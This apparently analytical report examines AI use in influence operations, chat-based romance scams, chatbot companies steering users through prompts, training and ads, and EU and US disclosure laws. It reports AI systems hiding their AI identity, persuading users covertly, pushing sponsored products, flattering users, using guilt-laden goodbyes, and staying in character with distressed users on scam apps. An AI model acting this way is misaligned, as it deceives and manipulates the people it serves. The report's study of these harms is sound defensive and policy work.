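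Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter is the best-known earlier case. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so the result doesn't prove that it failed completely. They attribute part of the campaign's weakness to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI can reduce. But AI doesn't solve the problem of most content reaching the same few users, and the French agency had plenty of articles.

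Two cases from October 2026 were the first that OpenAI has considered high-impact. It gave a Russian operation in Latin America a 5 and an Iranian one a 4. Russian operatives invented a woman named Mia Clark and presented her as the head of a think tank, the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's Latin American employees produced much of its published material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording about a plan to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.

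A denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people believed it. The Iranian operation used at least seven invented journalists to place articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though readers often left few comments, according to CyberScoop. Both operations gained an audience by deceiving a few useful people, such as editors and researchers. They are evidence that covert operations with AI personas can spread their messages widely, but not that thousands of AI personas can do so by talking to the public.

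Detected operations may, however, be weaker than undetected ones. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operator is still preparing it, and in several cases it banned the accounts before they could build an audience, so their low engagement partly reflects the ban. AI companies also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises such models. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some operators had switched to open-weight models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

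The bias can also run the other way, because successful operations attract attention. Anthropic began investigating the radio operation in the Central African Republic, which it rated Category Four, after a tip from outside investigators. Anthropic also chose its published cases for being notable or novel, so they may be more impressive than the average operation it finds.

Researchers could measure how much detectors miss by planting accounts themselves. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation* describes a yearly test in which researchers buy fake engagement for their own non-political posts and see how much the platforms remove. Because they know how much they bought, they can calculate how much the platforms missed. A similar test with AI personas, some crude and some sophisticated, would show whether detectors catch mainly the crude ones.

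Investigators could also compare their lists to estimate how many networks they have missed. If one team finds 40 networks, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together the teams have found 58, so they have missed about 42. The method assumes that the teams search independently, but AI companies exchange tips, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about the Kenyan tweets. Shared tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also too low if some operators hide from both teams in the same way, for example by using open-weight models.

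Neither count would show whether the hidden networks persuade anyone. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without it. After removing a network, a platform could use its own records to compare users the personas had approached with similar users they hadn't. Networks that had gone unnoticed for a year or more would be the most informative. If stronger operations hide better, these networks should have changed people's behaviour more in their first months than networks the platform caught early.

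## Romance and investment scams run by chat

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then talks them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The common name is "pig butchering", which some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. The scammers first contact huge numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or suspicious, then build trust with the rest through daily messages, and finally ask for money. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

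One operator can run these scams from a single playbook because the personas and the order of events change little between victims. But scamming a victim takes far more conversation than persuading a voter, and until recently people had to type all of it. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia use thousands of workers, many of them trafficked, in guarded compounds. NDTV reports that, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), people from at least 80 countries and territories have been found there. Poppy McPherson of Reuters relayed UNODC's estimate that scams of every kind cost East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88 billion and $114 billion in 2025.

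*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes one worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took from India to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each person fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so the great majority of the conversations can't have gone much beyond a greeting.

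### How much of the work is conversation

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims.

The study's best-known figure is that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that software could take over. It comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. Other compounds may divide the work differently. The figure also counts people by the stage they worked on, and nobody timed how much of their day was routine. Still, workers in several places described scripts, quotas and standard training, which supports the broader claim that much of the work is routine.

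The remaining 13% ran the business, laundered the proceeds and asked victims for money. Interviewees said that syndicates give the request for money to their most skilled people, since a mistake there wastes weeks of work, and Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep doing it. If everyone in the division cost the same and AI did the work of the other 87% at a tenth of the price, total labour costs would fall by 78%. The actual saving would be smaller, because senior staff presumably cost more. An operation that won the trust of twice as many victims would also need more senior staff to deal with them.

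### A week with an AI and a human

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI can build this kind of trust by having volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers, mostly from a university community, believed that both partners were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

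These 22 people trusted the AI more than the human overall, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.007). The AI also scored higher on emotional trust and on how connected people felt. It scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online communication too, but those differences were weaker and could be chance. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and the AI persuaded 46% to do so, compared with 18% for the human.

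With 22 participants, those percentages represent ten people and four. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. If only two of them did, that rises to 11 times in 100. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to install what they suggested. The compliance rates are therefore weak evidence of how many people would send their savings to a stranger.

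The trust result is more convincing, and attention is the most likely reason for it. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one found its company "almost addictive". The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs and lacked a real scammer's months of practice. But a worker with 100 open chats can give each person very little attention, while an AI can answer all of them properly.

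Several participants briefly suspected the AI but accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people could have noticed the signs during the chats if they had known to look for them, in which case a warning beforehand would have helped.

The developers' safeguards did not help. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same kind of persona and asked them directly, in 300 sessions, whether they were AI, and none of the replies disclosed it. The researchers also ran 250 AI-written romance-baiting dialogues through three content filters. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, had caught 98% of the tax scams in a comparison set, but it flagged only 2% of the romance dialogues, all for harmless remarks. The dialogues stopped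 before anyone asked for money, so they contained no single message that a filter judging one message at a time could identify as a scam.

### What scammers already do with AI

In most documented cases, AI does part of the work and a human scammer does the rest. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and used the model to translate them, draft a reply or polish the tone. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage.

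Outsiders have found the use of AI harder to see. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, identified little generative AI in romance scams in its 2025 report but has seen more since. Someone examining fake profiles from outside can't tell that a worker is copying replies from a chatbot, so the insiders are probably the better witnesses for that period.

C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation with Kinetz, found that little-known companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into tools for scam operations, including one that translates over 100 languages. Interpol officials said in Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) that cheap AI lets scam centres reach more potential victims and switch targets quickly. But UNODC found recruiters advertising for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and half a dozen other European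 languages, which suggests that translation software hasn't replaced people who speak them.

Scam operations still use forced labour alongside AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some of the members' conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts.

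Another Cambodian network automated more of the work. Its advertisements for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The conversations then continued through a mix of automated replies and workers using ChatGPT, and people handled the demands for money. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its evidence is mainly what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those messages suggest the network took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify the amounts.

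The clearest case of fully automated conversation is a different kind of fraud. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas powered by Claude exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or up to 94 per person on average. The studio charged users to keep messaging. Real people appeared in the same feed, one for every three AI personas, and did what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

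This case shows that thousands of AI personas can keep strangers talking for as long as the operator likes. It doesn't prove that AI can run a romance-baiting scam to the end, because persuading someone to invest their savings is harder than getting them to make small payments for chat.

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) simulated the whole scam sequence with no real victims. In 21 of 190 runs across 19 models, the model emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). All 21 runs used open-weight models. Very small models weren't capable enough, and safeguards stopped the leading companies' models.

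The tasks were different, so that last result doesn't necessarily contradict what happened on the dating apps. A cautious model can refuse a request for a bank transfer. The app studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion product, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made its money.

Cost has held automation back. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a commercial model. *Cheap Date?* now estimates that a mid-sized open-weight model cuts the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. Models have since become cheaper, and an operator who runs an open-weight model pays no developer for access.

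Gressel and colleagues predict that full automation is inevitable, partly because automated scams would not need compounds that police can raid. An expert told Fortune (2025) that language models "may eventually replace" the later steps too. Automation would reduce the demand for trafficked workers, but experts also told Fortune that foreign governments might then lose interest in the syndicates, since fewer of their citizens would be at risk.

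### Why low response rates protect people less

A scammer can earn a good income even if only about 1% of the people contacted reply. The same response rate to campaign texts in Wisconsin left an AI agent with too few conversations to affect a statewide election.

Suppose that contacting one person costs *c*, a share *r* of those contacted enter a conversation, each conversation costs *k* and the average victim loses *V*. The operator breaks even when a share *(k + c/r) / V* of conversations end in payment. For illustration, assume that contact costs 2 cents, the average victim loses $5,000, and a conversation lasting weeks costs $5 with AI or $50 with human workers. The AI figure would pay for a hundred of the five-cent chats in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and the tenfold difference is in line with the saving in *Cheap Date?*. The table shows how many conversations must end in payment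 for the operator to break even.

| Share of people contacted who converse | With AI | With human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as in Wisconsin | 1 in 690 | 1 in 96 |
| 0.09% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 69 |

If a scammer sent 1.1 million texts and had 10,000 conversations, as the Wisconsin group did, and 1 conversation in 200 ended in payment, fifty people would lose $250,000 between them. The operation would make a large profit with AI, which would bring its total cost to about $72,000, but would lose money with human workers, at $522,000. The scammer keeps every payment, whereas a campaign that wins over 300 voters from the same number of conversations usually gains nothing, because 300 votes rarely change who wins an election.

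The result depends heavily on the average loss. At $500 per victim and the Wisconsin response rate, the AI operation needs 1 payer in about 70 conversations and the human one needs 1 in 10. The calculation leaves out the cost of senior staff, money laundering and bribes. It also assumes that scammers court everyone who answers, whereas real compounds make human labour profitable by dropping unpromising people early.

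Cheaper conversations give scammers less reason to drop people who seem unlikely to pay. If someone has a 1% chance of paying, a $50 conversation is worthwhile only if that person could lose more than $5,000. At $5 per conversation, the threshold falls to $500. Scammers would then find it worthwhile to spend weeks talking to people they used to ignore for having too little money.

However, automated scams are more sensitive to the cost of reaching people. In the table, a tenfold drop in the response rate nearly quadruples the share of conversations that must end in payment with AI, but raises it by only about 40% with human workers, because wages make up most of their cost at either response rate. Blocking texts and deleting fake accounts should therefore hurt an automated operation proportionally more, though AI is still cheaper in both rows. The dating-app studio had less need to approach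 strangers, because people looking to meet someone installed its apps themselves.

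## Chatbot companies that steer their own users

The companies behind popular chatbots don't have to approach strangers either, and they reach far more people. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That is about 120,000 times as many as answered the AI texts in Wisconsin's judicial election.

Such a company can steer all these sessions by editing the system prompt. It can also use post-training, which takes longer but changes the model itself and leaves no written instruction that somebody could leak. Users have little reason to expect persuasion in either case, whereas a voter who gets a text about a candidate can usually guess what the sender wants.

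The formula for campaign texts needs an adjustment here. The company doesn't have to worry about response rates, but people use chatbots for recipes, homework and computer code, and many of them may never mention the subject on which the company wants to change their minds:

people moved = users × share who raise the subject × share moved when they do

A company could get around the middle factor by having the chatbot raise the subject itself. One chatbot did this in May 2025.

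### Grok and "white genocide"

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which people on the social network X can question in public by tagging it in a post. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's answers to unrelated questions brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an extermination campaign. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok answered the question and then began discussing South Africa.

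xAI announced that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt Grok used on X. The change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the person had got around its review process for prompt changes, and it promised additional checks. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

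Outsiders can't verify this account. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If the explanation is true, one employee briefly gained the reach of the whole company just by editing text.

Nobody measured whether Grok's remarks about South Africa persuaded anyone. They probably persuaded few people, because users noticed at once that the subject didn't belong in a conversation about baseball. If the instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for months.

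Publishing the prompts makes such instructions easier to find, provided the company is running the version it published. It doesn't reveal what a model has learned in training, and it didn't prevent the next scandal. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", after xAI had added a line to the prompt that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then removed the line, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A company can thus change every session at once without knowing quite what the change will do, as presumably happened with Grok.

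### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Kalla's eight-week experiment, published on 26 November 2026, tested a more discreet approach, in which a chatbot covertly argued with its users about an economic policy. The 3,160 participants included two comparison groups. One used an unmodified chatbot. The other did too, and afterwards had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, these effects would be about 1 and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden approach changed the share of people on each side by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21.

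Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. The study is the most direct evidence so far on what a chatbot company could achieve by slanting its answers, and it is reassuring. But it covers only one policy, and the topic had to come up before the chatbot could argue about it.

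The average presumably includes people who never mentioned the policy. If only one participant in ten mentioned it, the chatbot would have had to move those people by 0.34 standard deviations to produce the overall average, which is almost as much as the open conversation achieved. If everyone mentioned it regularly, hidden argument hardly works. The difference matters for a company that can pick its subject, because people may seldom discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot, but many ask about their health or their money, and more of them will ask about candidates in the week before an election.

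The open conversation probably also benefited from its timing, since it came at the end and its effect had little time to fade. In the *Science* experiments, roughly 40% of the shift remained after a month. If the same share of the 0.36 effect remained, it would be about 0.14, still four times the effect of the hidden approach.

The one-point estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had some 1,050 people, and chance could easily produce a one-point difference on a yes-or-no question. The true effect might be zero, or two or three points. In a country where 50 million adults use the same chatbot, a one-point effect would mean 500,000 people changing sides on the policy, though few of them might change their vote. By comparison, the Wisconsin texting agent probably changed a few hundred votes.

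*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave the chatbot a guaranteed chance to persuade and found more influence than Kalla's study. People discussed defence spending with a chatbot without knowing that it would argue from a particular set of values. A chatbot that favoured higher spending measurably shifted participants in that direction when it talked about economic stability and national strength. Liberals were more likely to resist, and the attempt backfired with some people whose values clashed with the message. Participants generally trusted the chatbot and often treated it as a neutral aide. The result fits the idea that Kalla's chatbot lacked opportunities to persuade, although a discussion on an assigned topic is also closer to an ordinary persuasion experiment.

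People who ask a chatbot for advice give it an opportunity to influence them. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly chose some of them to discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of inflation stayed much the same.

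Apparently, nobody set out to make the model favor thrift. But when a chatbot with a billion users has such a tendency, its developer influences household spending, intentionally or not, and could reverse the tendency in the next round of post-training.

### Steering shoppers

A company can use its chatbot to promote products whenever a user asks what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

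| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

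To measure accuracy, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Anyone who had noticed none scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, only 22.3% noticed any bias, and the figure was 14.6% when it also tried to hide the persuasion. Those who did notice could usually name the favoured books.

A better position in the list made little difference, with or without a chatbot, but the chatbot's comments about the books had a large effect. The five models did not differ reliably in how well they sold. Concealment cut the advantage over blind choice from 41 percentage points to 21, so a company that wants to escape notice gives up some sales, though far from all of them. The labels and the warning reduced the chatbot's success by less than six points, which could be due to chance.

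Participants could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and about two-thirds did. The share who kept the book did not differ reliably between the groups. Salvi and colleagues took this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. It may also mean that most people didn't care much which book they got, in which case the 61.2% measures how people choose when little is at stake. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot but hardly changed in the search group.

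Shoppers should be easier to steer than voters. Someone who asks for a novel wants a suggestion, has no opinion about most of the titles and loses little by accepting a poor one. The chatbot also decides which few books from a huge catalogue the person sees. Voters already know the main parties, often have long-standing loyalties and hear about the candidates from many other people. The shopper also decides within the session, while the effect on a voter may have weeks to fade. Large purchases such as a car or a pension are probably somewhere in between, because people compare offers and ask others before they commit.

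### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, but not this kind of persuasion. It introduced them in February 2026 as a company name, logo and link in a labelled "sponsored" section beneath the chat, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers don't see them. In August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and helped pay for the free version. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries.

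In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI also announced ads with pictures. It planned to show them first to American users, while ChatGPT generates images for them. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI maintains that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads to keep them away from emotionally vulnerable people.

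If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements are more like the paid placements in the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, than the chatbot that argued for sponsored books. They can also help someone looking for a product. But the rules cost OpenAI money if persuasion sells as well elsewhere as it did in the experiment. A billion dollars a year is less than one dollar for each weekly user. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are trying sponsored content in AI services after calling chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

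Advertisers can now send OpenAI records of which users bought something, so that OpenAI can measure how well the advertisements work. A company that wanted to train a model to sell would need the same records, though nothing indicates that OpenAI uses them for this. Political operators have no equivalent records.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an AI friend or partner. Most of them earn more when people stay longer, through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) investigated what happens when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

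The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies to the goodbye for emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37%. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish.

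The replies alone can't show whether the companies wanted this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues argue that it is the apps' default, because it appeared after only four exchanges. But Character.ai's users create many of its characters, and a model could have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction. Flourish shows that a company can avoid them.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Participants then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

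| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wanted to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretended to grab the user's arm and forbade them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complained that it hadn't got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protested that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
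| Claimed to exist only for the user and begged them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after one of these replies. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

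This is manipulation by the three-part definition because it works against a decision the person has already made and exploits their manners or curiosity. Participants also knew that Jessie was an AI, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice disclosing it.

The effect is small in absolute terms, less than a minute and a half even for the most successful reply. Some of it was almost unavoidable, because participants could find out what the "one more thing" was only by writing back. They had also met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier and were being paid. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might feel much more guilt, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

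The tactics can also drive customers away. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies did the most damage. The hint that kept people longest was neither needy nor coercive, so a company that tested its farewells would probably drop the coercive replies and keep the hint.

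### Influence that stays with the supplier

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. Equal access wouldn't fully solve this, because the company that trains the model still determines how well it argues for each side. Two rival campaigns that use the same model should roughly cancel each other out if it argues equally well for both. But suppose it moves people by 13 points when it argues for one party and by 11 for the other. If both parties reach the same voters equally often, opinion will drift towards the first party, and the second can't correct this by using more of the same model.

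A difference like this could arise without anyone planning it. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger models lean slightly left on average, and a model might argue better for the side it leans towards. The developer, not its customers, decides whether to correct such a lean.

The influence could also extend beyond politics. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that if people come to use one AI service for search, shopping and political information, its owner will gain great power even if each conversation has only a small effect. It adds that people have had similar fears about every new medium and often exaggerated them.

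Commercial pressure can lead a company to make its chatbot agree with users rather than promote the company's own opinions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people did, and that users trusted and preferred the flattering chatbots. A chatbot that agrees with everyone leaves a nation's average opinion roughly unchanged, though it may make individuals more certain of what they already think. A company that tries to change its users' minds risks making its chatbot less popular.

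Competition may restrain chatbot companies, because dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot. It works best against steering that people notice and dislike, such as Grok's remarks about South Africa or a companion chatbot that pressures users to stay when they try to leave. It is much less effective against steering like that in the book experiment, where more than three-quarters of the people steered perceived no bias, and participants rated shopping by chat as more satisfying than using the search page. Competition also rewards flattery if users prefer it.

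Distrust might protect people even when they can't detect the steering in a particular conversation. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes research in which people examined a recommendation more critically once they knew about a commercial motive. It also cites Farmer and Harding's finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for a product recommended by an AI than for one recommended by a human. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning about persuasive chatbots made people harder to sway on political topics. But in the book experiment, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label. People may also find it hard to stay suspicious of a usually helpful assistant that they use every day.

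*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes chatbots that present several perspectives instead of one. This might make users more aware that a question is open. If one company writes all the perspectives, though, it still decides which ones to include and how well to argue each one.

Outside testers can look for steering without relying on users to notice it, by putting the same questions to a chatbot thousands of times and comparing the answers before and after an update. If a chatbot went from recommending a certain brand in 20% of its answers to 25%, about 1,100 questions before the update and 1,100 after it would usually be enough to detect the difference. At five cents each, the questions would cost $110 in total, far less than measuring opinions in thousands of people for eight weeks, as Kalla did.

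However, the testers have to guess which subjects to ask about, and they need to use the same app as the public. If they connect to the model directly, they bypass the app's system prompt and can't detect an instruction in it. A company could also recognise test accounts and treat them differently. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives and logs. And if a model has leaned one way since its first release, comparing it with earlier versions won't reveal the lean, so the testers must decide what a neutral answer would be.

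## Disclosure rules and whether they reduce persuasion

Most laws on AI conversation rely on identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to an AI. Very few require intent disclosure, which means telling people what the operator has told the AI to persuade them of, and how. The evidence so far suggests that identity disclosure hardly weakens persuasion, while intent disclosure can cut it by about half.

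### Who must tell whom in the EU

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its main duty is on providers, the companies or other bodies that develop an AI system and offer or use it under their own name. They must design any system meant to interact directly with people so that it is clear to them, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, makes an exception where this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

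Organisations that use an AI system, known as deployers, have a separate duty to label deepfakes and to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A campaign that rents a texting agent is a deployer, and the vendor has to build in the notice, whereas a campaign that develops its own agent is a provider. Neither campaign has to label the agent's individual replies, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. An AI account that argues about immigration on an open forum may need to label its comments, while an agent that makes the same points to voters individually needs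 only the opening notice.

Under the guidelines, which aren't binding, the exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the system is an AI, as with a coding assistant for professional developers. A notice in the terms and conditions doesn't count as disclosure, and neither does a vague word such as "assistant". The Wisconsin agent that called itself a "virtual assistant" might have fallen short. One notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as AI companions and financial advice. An AI must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. In the romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues, commercial models with a false persona did not do so in any of the 300 sessions.

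The Commission also wants AI agents to name the person they are acting for, which Article 50 doesn't mention. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, points out that the Commission also extends the article from systems intended to interact with people to agents merely capable of it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether these readings are correct.

The disclosure rule doesn't apply if a person uses AI to draft replies, then properly reviews and sends them, which is roughly how some scam workers use ChatGPT. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. An undisclosed experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might therefore be lawful under Article 50, although data protection law and research ethics would still apply.

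Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office is responsible in some cases, such as when one company makes both the chatbot and the underlying model.

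The EU amended the Act shortly before Article 50 took effect, through Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment left unchanged the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, but gave providers of existing systems four more months, until 2 December, to add the machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It also removed the Commission's power to approve industry codes on marking and labelling through a formal legal act. The Council of the EU (2026) considered such an act unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect.

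### American state laws and political texts

NPR reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose the AI in the first message, but the statutes require less than that.

| Rule | When the operator must disclose the AI | Does it cover agents that text voters? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | When it would otherwise be deceiving people to make a sale or influence a vote | Only in some cases |
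| California's SB 243 (2025) | When a reasonable person would take a companion chatbot for a human | Almost certainly not |
| North Dakota's HB 1167 (2025) | When political content uses AI to impersonate a human visually or audibly | Doubtful if the agent only writes |
| New Jersey bill | Before a chatbot gives voters information about an election or candidate | Yes, if it becomes law |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the operator also means to deceive them about the content of the communication. A campaign whose agent hides that it is an AI but answers every question truthfully may therefore be legal. The statute also doesn't specify when the operator must disclose the bot. It defines a bot as an "automated online account" (Akin Gump, *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use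 of Undeclared Bots*, 2019), and it isn't clear whether this includes a phone number that sends texts.

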